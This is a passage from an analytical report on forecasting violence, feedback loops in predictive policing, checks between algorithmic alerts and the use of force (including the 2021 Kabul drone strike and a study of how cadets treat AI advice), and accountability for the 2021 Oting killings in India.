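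The researchers forecast each test year with models trained on the earlier years, using a weighted average of four methods. They tried to predict hot spots, meaning places with five or more incidents in a year, and escalations, meaning increases of one standard deviation from the year before (about 4.7 incidents in Indonesia and 3.4 in Colombia).

The researchers report results at a cautious threshold, which maximizes overall accuracy, and a wide one, which catches as much violence as possible while keeping overall accuracy above half. The shares of wrong warnings below come from applying Bayes' rule to the published rates and could be off by about five percentage points.

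| Forecast | Share of places affected each year | Cautious: caught | Cautious: warnings wrong | Wide: caught | Wide: warnings wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot spots, Indonesia | 13% | 61% | 23% | 98% | 79% |
| Hot spots, Colombia | 8% | 44% | 37% | 97% | 85% |
| Escalations, Indonesia | 3% | 5% | 65% | 96% | 95% |
| Escalations, Colombia | 5% | 5% | 71% | 91% | 92% |

A government with few troops could make good use of the cautious hot-spot forecast for Indonesia, which was correct about three times in four. The escalation forecasts are close to useless at either threshold. The cautious one missed 95% of escalations, and the wide one flagged more than half of all Colombian municipalities and more than two thirds of Indonesian subdistricts. The cautious escalation forecast for Indonesia was still 96% accurate, but a forecast of no escalations at all would have been slightly more accurate.

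### Why old hot spots are easier to forecast than new outbreaks

Most of what makes a place violent changes slowly. Rugged terrain was one of the best predictors of violence in Colombia, while religious and ethnic diversity and the make-up of the local economy were good predictors in Indonesia. Models that used only fixed factors like these predicted hot spots with an AUC of 0.92 in Indonesia and 0.88 in Colombia, compared with 0.94 and 0.92 for the full models. Adding factors that change from year to year, such as crop prices, weather and natural disasters, rarely improved the predictions.

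The researchers also removed each place's historical average and used the models to predict only whether the coming year would be more or less violent than usual. The models explained about 1% of the variation in Indonesia. In Colombia, their predictions were worse than a constant guess.

Blattman and colleagues offer several explanations. Outbreaks may have chance causes, or causes that nobody measures, such as a loss of trust between neighbours. The models may also have had too few years of training data. When the researchers trained them on half the places over the whole period and tested them on the other half, factors that change over time, such as weather, became more useful for prediction. Yearly data are also coarse, and phone records or daily incident reports might work better.

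The last explanation is that armed groups and armies react. Attackers may strike where nobody expects them, and troops sent to a high-risk village may prevent the violence there. An army that acts on its forecasts therefore can't easily tell a false alarm from an attack it prevented, unless it leaves some high-risk places without extra troops for comparison.

### How patrols shape the records

In Liberia, interviewers asked about violence in every village, whereas police and army records come largely from the places where police and soldiers go. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes a critic of PredPol who said its model suits earthquakes because "you have seismographs everywhere".

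Suppose an army has one patrol to cover two villages, Upper and Lower, and each village has ten violent incidents a month. Residents of each village report two of the ten, and the patrol finds four more in the village where it is sent. The army's files begin with 12 incidents in Upper and 11 in Lower, and every month the army sends the patrol to the village with more incidents on file.

| | Actual incidents in each village since the start | On file for Upper | On file for Lower |
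|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| After 1 month | 10 | 18 | 13 |
| After 6 months | 60 | 48 | 23 |
| After 12 months | 120 | 84 | 35 |

After a year, Upper looks 2.4 times as violent as Lower. The patrol has never visited Lower, because Upper started with one more recorded incident. If soldiers also log the herders they stop as suspicious contacts, Upper's file will grow even in a month without violence.

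Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, simulated this loop with drug crime in Oakland, California. They ran PredPol's algorithm on police records and compared the areas it selected with an estimate, based on public health data, of where drug users lived. According to The Markup (2021), they found that the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. PredPol answered that its algorithm uses no data on race, but locations in police records can carry the same information. HRDAG, the human rights data group behind the study, explains in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the loop doesn't depend on the estimate of where drug users live, because directed patrols make even a representative set of records unrepresentative.

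Ensign and colleagues proved how such a loop ends, using an urn with red balls for one district and black balls for another. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol that district and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. When both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols sent to either one can settle anywhere between none and all, depending on the starting balls and early luck. When the rates are 10% and 11%, the share sent to the district with 11% approaches 100%, because its balls multiply faster, like savings at a higher interest rate.

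A later simulation used figures from Oakland. Allocating patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would have sent 57% of them to the busiest district and 43% to the second busiest, but the simulated police ended up sending every patrol to the busiest.

Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop. If reports and police discoveries count equally, the researchers' formula puts the busiest district's share at about 60%, close to the correct 57%. But this assumes that people report crime at the same rate everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá by Nil-Jana Akpinar and others that used only crimes reported by victims. Districts where people reported less got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their real crime rate. In a counterinsurgency, people may stay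 silent because an armed group would punish them for reporting, so a village under its control could look peaceful.

Ordinary methods have the same flaw. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback loops with both predictive software and simple maps of past crime. The software was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some runs it sent more officers to White neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias depends on the local records.

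### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the incidents that patrols find. If police spend 90% of their days in one of two districts with equal crime and 10% in the other, they will find about nine times as many incidents in the first. Under the proposal, they would discard 90% of the incidents found in the first district and 10% of those found in the second. If they found 90 incidents in the first and 10 in the second, they would keep nine from each. In the researchers' simulations, this brought PredPol's forecasts close to the true crime rates, though with a lot of noise.

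The method would fail for Upper and Lower, because the patrol never goes to Lower and the army would have to discard everything it found in Upper. To use the method, an army would have to send some patrols to low-ranked villages and record how often it did so. The method also assumes that patrols and residents' reports both reveal incidents in proportion to how many there are, and Ensign and colleagues concede that it may fail otherwise.

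Another approach is to look for areas whose records seem unusual. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes software that groups areas with similar crime patterns and checks whether each area's records fit those of its group. A mismatch could help an army decide where to ask questions, but it doesn't show how much crime is missing from the records.

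### Forecasting in conflict areas since 2025

Security forces in several conflict areas have the data to forecast where violence will happen, and some have announced tools for doing so. In *Tracing The Rise of Predictive Policing in India*, the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in lists crime records, arrests and emergency calls among the data that such tools can use to direct patrols. According to India's Press Information Bureau, the national crime-record software runs in all 268 police stations in Jammu and Kashmir and all 102 in Manipur, a state with a long history of insurgency.

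In December 2025, police in Jammu and Kashmir announced an agreement with the technical institute IIT Jammu to build an AI-based "security grid", according to Republic Bharat's *J&K Police To Have Artificial Intelligence-Based (AI) Next-Generation Security Grid Soon* (2025). The grid may or may not include forecasts. Colombia's police were already using hot-spot maps.

There seems to be no public evaluation, by a force or by outsiders, of any forecast that has guided patrols in a conflict area since 2025. Vendors do publish figures. Innefu, an Indian company, says deployed systems have forecast crime events with "over 75% accuracy", but gives no false positive rate.

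### From a village to the people in it

A forecast that labels a place high-risk gives soldiers little information about any one resident they meet there. Five incidents in a year in a municipality of 37,000 could be the work of a dozen men, some of whom live elsewhere.

A small change in suspicion can still greatly affect how a soldier interprets what he sees. Suppose he sees a man on a motorcycle at night, when fighters are 20 times as likely as civilians to be riding. If he believes that 0.2% of local men are fighters, the sighting raises the probability that this man is one to about 4%. If a high-risk label on the village leads him to believe that 5% are, the same sighting raises it to 51%. If earlier reports of night riders contributed to that label, he is counting the same evidence twice.

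Some of the predictors would make this worse. The Liberian lasso model kept only five of its 56 risk factors, and the strongest was whether a minority tribe had a place in the town's leadership. That may be a reasonable clue about where to send a mediator, but treating it as grounds for suspecting residents would penalise towns for sharing power.

The best evidence on how labeling a place high-risk affects people comes from American policing. In November 2019, the city that Jabri studied changed which crimes it fed into PredPol, so officers received new boxes while the software kept calculating the old ones without showing them to officers. Jabri compared boxes that officers had received with similar ones they hadn't. Sending officers to a box prevented about three serious crimes per 1,000 boxes, with no sign that crime moved next door. But it also widened the gap between Black and white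 people in arrests for serious violent crime, mainly because police arrested fewer white people. There was weaker evidence that police arrested more Black people for traffic incidents.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, reports a randomised trial in Los Angeles that found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when software chose the hot spots and days when human analysts did. This result and Jabri's seem to conflict, but both can be true because the trial compared two ways of choosing hot spots, while Jabri compared boxes with and without directed patrols. A hot spot chosen by an analyst may change how officers treat people as much as one chosen by software.

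Neither study measured the use of force, and no public case shows that a forecast led an army to loosen its rules for firing. Officials have, however, loosened those rules for designated areas, as the United States did in Somalia in 2017. The "guilt by location" that a researcher saw in Mali's drone strikes may work in the same way, but without a published map. If a force already ties its rules to areas, it could use risk forecasts to choose which areas they cover.

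### When a wrong warning costs little

If the Liberian government had used the logistic regression forecast to send mediators, they would have visited 168 villages and reached 37 of the 40 where violence later occurred. The other 131 visits would have used some fuel and time, and perhaps settled a few disputes. Visiting all 242 villages would have reached the last three but taken 74 more trips, so the forecast would have saved a modest amount of money.

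If the government had instead used the same forecast to send soldiers to search houses, they would have entered 131 villages with no reported violence that year. The average town in the study had about 3,100 people, so the searches could have affected several hundred thousand residents.

MIT Technology Review argued in 2019 that public conflict models were already good enough to direct aid and warn people in danger. That is plausible for lasting hot spots, where the models work best. A warning also leaves the decision to residents, who would be harmed by a mistake and can weigh the warning against what they know about their own village.

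Even these uses can do harm. Aid sent to a flagged village may leave less for one the model missed, and militants may punish villagers who talk to visiting officials. The records also need careful interpretation. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a computer model of Bolivia, separates actual from reported violence because people who trust the authorities more also report more. If mediators win a village's trust and its residents start to report every threat, a forecast built on those reports will rank the village as more dangerous the following year.

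## Checks between an alert and the use of force

When a sensor, a score or a drone crew flags someone, an analyst and a commander are supposed to check the alert before soldiers fire. The analyst examines the evidence and reports what he thinks it shows. The commander, often with a lawyer's advice, decides whether to attack. Rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force, limit what the commander can approve. They usually also set a standard of certainty, such as the "near certainty" that American forces in Somalia needed until 2017.

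People attach different numbers to words such as "likely". If an analyst uses it to mean 60% and the commander takes it to mean 90%, the commander will expect one mistake in ten such targets, when the analyst's estimate implies four. In 2022 the Pentagon told its Joint Staff to standardise the terms that operations and intelligence staff use for levels of certainty. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, judged that the work done so far may not meet that instruction. Its separate advice on targeting terms, from February 2026, is classified.

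Software adds its own errors. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that a model using statistical inference will always get some cases wrong. A force that attacks based on the model's output has therefore accepted some rate of wrong attacks, whether or not anyone has written the rate down.

### Police rules and war rules

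Human rights law governs policing, including policing by soldiers. Under the United Nations' 1990 principles on firearms, officers may shoot only when less extreme means are not enough, chiefly to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They may kill intentionally only when they cannot otherwise protect life. Belonging to an armed group does not by itself make a suspect an imminent threat.

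The law of armed conflict also applies once the fighting between a state and an organised armed group is intense enough. Troops may then attack the group's fighters, even sleeping ones, without first trying to arrest them. Civilians keep their protection except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 50 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one.

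That article covers wars between states, and the second protocol, on internal wars, has no such sentence. The United States never ratified the first protocol, but since 2023 the Pentagon has told commanders in its law of war manual to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Governments also disagree about how much doubt counts. Britain reads the article as covering only substantial doubt that remains after a commander has weighed the information. Attackers must in any case do everything feasible to verify a target, as Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) explains.

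The same alert can therefore justify very different actions:

| Alert | Under law enforcement rules | Under the law of armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| A phone score marks a man asleep at home as a probable fighter | Investigate, and arrest him if the evidence is good enough | Attack only after verifying that he is a fighter, and only if the expected civilian harm is not excessive |
| A camera detects someone in a closed zone at night | Stop and question; shoot only if he threatens life | Presume he is a civilian, since location alone does not make him a target |
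| A face match finds a man wanted for feeding militants | Arrest | Arrest; giving food is not normally direct participation in the fighting |
| A drone crew sees a man aiming a rocket launcher at a base | Shoot if nothing less will stop him | Attack |

A false alert about a sleeping man leads to a wrongful arrest under police rules but may lead to his death under war rules, even with the same software and the same precision. Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* describes how treating a situation as war expands who may be attacked, where and when. A government that chooses to treat a situation as war therefore also makes every false positive more dangerous.

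Many forces work under rules that match neither column. India treats the insurgency in Kashmir as a matter of public order, but a special powers act allows its officers, after a warning, to fire on people who defy a ban on gatherings or on carrying weapons. The ban can cover "things capable of being used as weapons", which could include a woodcutter's axe.

Police rules don't prevent deaths if officers misread the threat. In March 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army, believing they were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. The three were unarmed and their car held no bomb. AI played no role. In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed what their superiors had told them. It still held Britain responsible, by ten votes to nine, partly because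 the authorities had let the suspects into Gibraltar and had not allowed enough for the chance that their intelligence was wrong.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

An American strike in Kabul followed a similar misreading of a car. On 26 August 2021, during the evacuation from the city's airport, an attack by the Afghan branch of Islamic State killed 13 American troops and at least 170 Afghan civilians, and American commanders expected another. NZ Herald reported that intercepts, informants and aerial surveillance had led them to a compound about three miles from the airport that they believed the group's planners were using.

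General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of CENTCOM, said at a press briefing that troops at the airport received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike, some of them conflicting (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. This was a weak clue because the car was common; *US strike that killed 10 civilians in Kabul relied on intel search* (Szoldra, 2021) calls it "ubiquitous". McKenzie said the military sent up to six Reaper drones to watch the compound on the morning of 29 August, and a white Corolla arrived.

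| Local time | What the drone crews saw |
|---|---|
| 8:52 | The Corolla stops at the compound. Two men get out and take a bag from a third. |
| 9:05 | The car picks up another man, who is carrying a bag. |
| 9:35 | The men go into a compound that includes an office of Nutrition and Education International. |
| 11:19 | They unload bags and jugs from the boot, then drive off. |
| 12:11 to 1:27 | The car stops at an office building. |
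| 2:00 to 3:47 | Back at the aid group's compound, several men load the boot. |
| 4:11 to 4:39 | The driver drops off his passengers one by one. |
| 4:51 | He backs into a compound three kilometres from the airport. |
| 4:53 | A Hellfire missile hits the car. |

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. The crew mistook containers of water in the boot for explosives. Around the time the men unloaded the car that morning, the Americans received intelligence that an Islamic State cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies, which seemed to match the unloading.

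Nearly everything the crews saw that day had one cause, a day's work at an aid group, just as the signs that made pine nut harvesters look like fighters had one cause. Eight hours of video therefore added much less evidence than it seemed to. The last hour was arguably evidence against an attack, because the men went home one at a time, which men about to attack an airport have little reason to do.

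The strike cell, the team that controlled the attack, reported one man in the car and one beside it. It thought the area was clear of civilians, and to reduce the risk to bystanders it chose to fire while the car was parked. CIVIC, a civilian-protection group, lists ten people killed: Ahmadi; his children Zamir (20), Faisal (16) and Farzad (10); his cousin Naser (30); and the children Arwin (7), Benyamin (6), Malika (3), Somaya (3) and Hayat (2).

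The military at first took the fireball as proof of explosives in the car. It later judged that a propane tank behind the car had most likely ignited. About six hours after the strike, CENTCOM acknowledged possible civilian deaths, but General Mark Milley was still calling the strike righteous on 1 September. Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike* reports that CENTCOM records, obtained by the New York Times under the freedom of information law, show that officers knew within hours that children had died. McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September.

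Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part directly. His full report is classified. The Department of Defense's one-page summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the deaths to "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias (the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes) and breakdowns in communication. Said found no violation of the law of war and told reporters that the strike was "an aggregate process breakdown", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). CBS News reported that nobody had noticed the child who was visible in the video two minutes before the launch.

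Sami Said recommended measures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information during an operation, and a review of how crews check for civilians. He left discipline to the chain of command, and the Wikipedia article *August 2021 Kabul drone strike* records that nobody was disciplined.

McKenzie and Said both cautioned against drawing wider conclusions from the strike. McKenzie said it was a self-defence strike on a threat that seemed imminent, for which the rules required only "reasonable certainty", and that planned strikes would probably have to meet a higher standard. He also said it was "not a rushed strike", yet that the military had no time to study the car's pattern of life. Both statements may be true. A few more days of video might have shown that Ahmadi made the same trip every day and that no attack followed. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone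 Program After the Kabul Strike* nevertheless argues that Said's account raises questions about the basic methods of the drone programme. The strikes on pine nut harvesters in Afghanistan and a wedding party in Mali support that view, because crews there also misread ordinary behaviour, even though they were not defending an evacuation.

### Whether a machine flagged the car

In April 2026 Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* raised a "very real possibility" that software had matched Ahmadi's car to a pattern learned from car bombs. It argues that Maven and similar systems in Afghanistan could search drone video for such patterns, and that loading containers into a car would fit one. It compares the strike to one in southern Lebanon in November 2023, in which an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and three granddaughters after the family had loaded water into a car. AI's role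 in the Lebanon strike is unknown, and the article says that nobody can know how either target was selected.

The public evidence from Kabul gives the idea little support. McKenzie said the military chose the car because it stopped at a compound already under watch. The one-page summary attributes the mistake to how people interpreted intelligence and the car's movements, and mentions no software. The article describes confirmation bias as a common problem with AI, but Said was using the term for the people in the strike cell. The strike keeps the label "AI role absent" only with respect to Maven, which Kraus ruled out. It is unknown whether any other software helped sort the intercepts or the video.

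### How people treat a machine's advice

In Kabul the people misled themselves, but an analyst can also err by trusting a machine too much or too little. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested future officers for both errors.

The experiment, run in May 2025, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

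Participants looked at pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that the researchers attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The results below cover only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer for themselves.

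| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first two percentages are shares of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the researchers' statistical model predicts that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age, trust in AI and knowledge of it.

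The researchers interpret the last row as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right, and conclude that this was far more common than automation bias. The row probably overstates distrust, because the 516 rounds analysed seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 519, which is almost exactly the number analysed. Cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice, so in many of these rounds they probably already had the right answer and no reason to switch. The researchers acknowledge that confidence in a first answer could explain some of the refusals.

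Civilians can also die when operators distrust a machine that is correct. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under stress, rejected the identification. Aegis was automated but did not use AI in the modern sense.

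The cadets' low rate of automation bias may not carry over to an analyst reviewing suspected insurgents, because nothing in a video shows whether a man on a path is a fighter, whereas a cadet could check the shape of a tail. The researchers left out the harder rounds, in which participants could not check the answer, though these most resemble judging a person's status. Real systems may also be right often enough for people to stop checking. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which the researchers cite, found that people make more automation errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

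Cadets were also more likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). That is sensible if the tests resembled the task. But if a detector was tested only on trucks and empty-handed people, an analyst who hears that it passed extensive tests may trust it too much when it labels an object a rifle.

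Commanders can also issue orders that trust an AI system too much. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Lavender's targets were reviewed in seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders accepted. Training analysts to be sceptical would not fix a confidence threshold that a headquarters had set too low.

### What each safeguard would change

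The table compares safeguards in the invented valley, starting from the case in which the phone software sends 90 correct alerts and 190 false ones. It shows how many alerts of each kind remain after one further check, using assumed rates for each check.

| Check added | Fighters still flagged | Civilians still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 190 | 32% |
| Second source with independent errors, which flags 90% of fighters and 1% of civilians | 81 | 2 | 98% |
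| Second source that repeats half of the false alarms | 81 | 95 | 46% |
| Red team that rejects 60% of false alerts and 10% of correct ones | 81 | 76 | 52% |
| Calendar of local work that explains two thirds of false alerts and 10% of correct ones | 81 | 63 | 56% |
| Emblem recognition, if two of the flagged civilians are marked aid workers | 90 | 188 | 32% |

Checking an alert against a second source improves precision more than any other check, provided that the two sources' errors are independent. In Kabul the strike cell compared the video with dozens of reports, but those described threats to the airport in general and contained little about this driver. Looking up the address where the car spent much of the day might have revealed the aid group. Human sources also make mistakes, and an informant may name a man to settle a quarrel.

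A red team challenges a plan, here by arguing that the target is harmless. It sees the same video as the analyst, so it cannot add information that nobody has collected. It could, however, have questioned how he interpreted the jugs and asked why a suspected bomber was taking his passengers home.

In a local trial before any armed use, soldiers would run the software for a few months, visit everyone it flagged and count the false alerts. The commander would learn how precise the software is, but the trial wouldn't make it more precise. If software flags none of *n* harmless people, its false positive rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3 ÷ *n*, so the trial has to be large. To show that the rate is below one in 5,000, which the invented district needed for 90% precision, the army would have to watch about 15,000 civilians without a false alert.

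The trial would also have to cover the harvest and the fishing season, because both change how people move. Just Security proposes that senior commanders certify before deployment that a targeting system works given the aid groups and civilian conditions in the area. Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system in another, and says armies should not test systems in live attacks. It wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have stronger safeguards.

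One check is a rule that an alert may start a search but not a strike. Precision stays at 32%, but the 190 civilians flagged are questioned instead of attacked. A search can still go badly, especially at night, and some of the people searched will resent it.

The rule is easy to evade. An alert prompts a drone flight, and the crew sees a man loading a car, which looks suspicious because of the alert. A stricter version would require the other evidence to justify an attack without the alert. In the invented district, where the odds that any one person is a fighter are 1 to 499, a commander who wants 90% certainty needs evidence about 4,500 times as likely to come from a fighter as from a civilian. If he counts the phone alert, the other evidence needs to be only 50 times as likely to come from a fighter. The stricter rule would therefore rule out many attacks on real fighters.

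**Local knowledge.** A calendar of harvests, weekly markets and fishing seasons costs little, and villagers can supply it. It works only if it reaches the people who plan strikes, and nobody has shown that the elders' letter about the pine nut harvest did. Fighters can exploit it, as the four motorbikes in the market at Bouro suggest. Villagers who supply it may be punished as informers, as fishers on Lake Chad already fear. An army would also have to avoid treating everyone whose activity is not on the calendar as hostile.

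The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and objects that the Geneva Conventions protect. Just Security found no Pentagon requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers. It proposes pass-or-fail tests in which a system fails if it recommends a strike where an emblem is present. It also proposes a working group, led by the International Committee of the Red Cross, to set standards for training data.

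The tests are practical and would save some lives. But farmers, herders and fishers carry no emblem, so the tests would improve overall precision very little. A thermal camera may not show a painted cross, because the paint is about as warm as the metal around it. Aid groups use many different logos, and fighters may misuse them. In April 2024 Israeli forces struck a visibly marked convoy of the aid group World Central Kitchen in Gaza, which suggests that markings alone don't guarantee protection. It is unknown whether AI played a role.

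A log for each alert would record the score, the threshold, the evidence the reviewer opened, how long the review took and the outcome. It would let a force calculate the precision of its alerts and notice a reviewer who approves everything, though only after the fact. Supervisors could also add known false alerts to the queue and count how many are approved, which would measure automation bias on the job. Just Security has called on Congress to make the Pentagon disclose which algorithms contributed to civilian harm, including those that only advised. CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether AI had helped with the 2024 strike on Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, which such a log might have shown.

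### When there is no time to check

Soldiers have good reasons to object to slow checks. A mortar crew may pack up within minutes. Four of the checks in the table above let nine fighters go, and any of them might kill soldiers or villagers the next day. In Kabul the car was harmless but the threat was real, and the following day rockets were fired at the airport from near the watched compound. The Corolla had parked three kilometres from the airport and could have reached it in under four minutes at 50 kilometres an hour. American troops could hardly have driven out to search it, because the Taliban controlled the city.

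This argument is strongest when the crew can see the attack, because a man aiming a rocket launcher needs little checking. It is much weaker for a man whom software has scored as a fighter and who is asleep at home, since he will probably still be there after another day of checking. Human Rights Watch adds that a force that chooses a faster method of attack cannot then use lack of time to excuse skipping precautions.

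In Kabul the enemy created the time pressure, but the strike cell still had eight hours, which it used to collect more of the same kind of evidence. The military had also closed the airport gates, a defence that did not depend on knowing who was in the car. The closure kept evacuees out too, but it could be reversed if it was a mistake.

Officials of the Joint Staff and the combatant commands, which run American operations, told the DoD Office of Inspector General that misidentifying targets wastes munitions and takes staff away from their normal duties. They also warned that civilian casualties can increase local resistance and prolong a conflict.

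### The Pentagon's civilian harm programme since 2025

The Pentagon had begun to adopt some of these checks. Its August 2022 Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan set out 133 actions under 11 objectives. The Army restarted a school for red teams in 2023, and the Joint Special Operations Command added cognitive bias training to its mission rehearsals. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was to advise commanders, and a shared database was to record reports of harm in a standard form.

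According to the inspector general, the department had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four by February 2025. Fourteen parts of the department struggled to hire qualified staff, and the steering committee did not say which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024.

In February 2025 the Army's secretary and the Pentagon's acting policy chief proposed to abolish or sharply reduce the centre. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision on the proposals by April 2026, but the cuts went ahead. The Army stopped paying for red team instructors and for the database, which was due to start operating in October 2025. The Intercept (2026) reported that the centre's staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025, and that the Pentagon was developing an AI assistant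 to speed up assessments of civilian harm. An assistant that relied on the same intelligence that had misled the crew would repeat the crew's mistakes.

Over the same period, the administration lowered the level of command needed to authorise lethal force and widened the categories of target, according to more than a dozen current and former national security personnel interviewed for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026).

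In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general warned that the department might not be complying with federal law on civilian casualties. The department's policy chief did not agree that it needed a plan to ensure compliance. Army Times (2026) reported an accusation in Congress that the department was already breaking the law.

It is hard to establish whether the cuts have killed anyone. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports the Pentagon's count for 2025, which excludes strikes on boats. That number depends on how many strikes there were and where, as the comparison of strikes in Somalia showed. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the toll. They may be right, but the department never finished the programme, and no published study has measured its effect on misidentification.

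Hegseth cut the civilian-protection program although senior officers had advised him to keep it, according to an August 2026 report, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026). By the end of that month the Pentagon was considering restoring part of the program, according to *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Bowman and Fadel, 2026). In September a multinational group on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters in Belgium. The United States had helped found the group but sent no delegation, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

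## Investigation and liability after civilians are killed by mistake

When a strike or an ambush kills civilians by mistake, the force responsible usually holds most of the evidence and often has a say in whether anyone goes to trial. Officials in India, Turkey and Nigeria have each conceded that their forces killed a group of villagers they mistook for militants. None of the three cases has led to a publicly reported conviction.

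### Oting, India, 2021

On 4 December 2021, eight men from Oting, a village in the north-eastern state of Nagaland, were driving home in a pickup from the coal mine where they worked. Soldiers of the army's 21 Para Special Forces were waiting beside the road for militants of a banned Naga separatist group. The soldiers opened fire on the pickup at 4:26 pm, killing six of the men and badly wounding the other two. That night villagers attacked the soldiers, who still had the bodies with them. The soldiers shot dead seven more people, and one paratrooper died. The next day security forces killed a protester in the town of Mon, bringing the number of civilians killed to fourteen.

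Home minister Amit Shah expressed regret in Parliament. He said the soldiers had signalled the vehicle to stop and fired when it tried to flee, The Wire reported. The army later said its scouts had mistaken a hunting rifle and a dao, a blade that many Naga villagers carry to work, for militants' weapons. One of the two survivors told a magistrate that they were simply driving when shooting began from in front and behind.

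A special team set up by Nagaland's police found that the soldiers had fired without identifying or challenging the people in the pickup, according to Eastern Mirror (2022). According to the charge sheet, which The Wire obtained, an informant told a soldier at about 3:30 pm that the militants were heading for Wapnyu, at least ten kilometres from the ambush, and sent a photograph of their guide. The soldier asked the commander to move the ambush. The commander had the guide's phone tracked, and its location confirmed the tip. At 3:50 he sent the photograph to some of his men and told them to be alert, without telling them where the guide was going.

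If this is true, mistaken identity explains only part of what happened. The soldiers in the ambush may well have believed they were shooting at militants. But their commander had good reason to think that no militants would come down that road. The base rate there was therefore close to zero, and a rifle and a blade in a workers' pickup were almost no evidence of militancy. The police did not establish why he withheld the information, and no court has tested the police account.

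The commander said that the shooting was controlled and lasted four or five seconds, but a student who heard it recorded 48 seconds of it on his phone, and the police counted more than 250 rounds. The unit's commanding officer said that a general had approved the plan but could not produce a written order. The army's own inquiry found breaches of standard procedure, but the army has not published the report.

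The incident belongs under "AI role absent" because, according to the police account, soldiers watching the road made the identification. The only technology mentioned in that account is phone tracking, which produced a correct result.

The police charged all 30 soldiers with offences including murder and destroying evidence. However, section 6 of the Armed Forces (Special Powers) Act bars prosecutions, lawsuits and other legal proceedings over acts done under the Act's powers unless the central government agrees.

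| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 March 2022 | Police investigators seek permission to prosecute |
| 30 May 2022 | Police file charges against the 30 soldiers |
| 19 July 2022 | The Supreme Court halts the case on petitions from soldiers' wives |
| 28 February 2023 | The defence ministry refuses permission |
| 16 April 2024 | Nagaland asks the Supreme Court to overturn the refusal |
| 15 July 2024 | The court tells the central government to answer |
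| 17 September 2024 | Another bench of the court closes the criminal case |
| 16 December 2024 | The court's registrar gives the government four more weeks to reply |
| 3 December 2026 | Nagaland's petition is still pending |

In *Rabina Ghale & Anr. versus Union of India & Ors* (September 2024), the Supreme Court of India did not consider whether the soldiers had made a mistake. The judges held that the case could not continue without the government's permission, but said it could resume if the government ever gave it. They declined to order the army to discipline anyone, leaving that to the army's "sole discretion".

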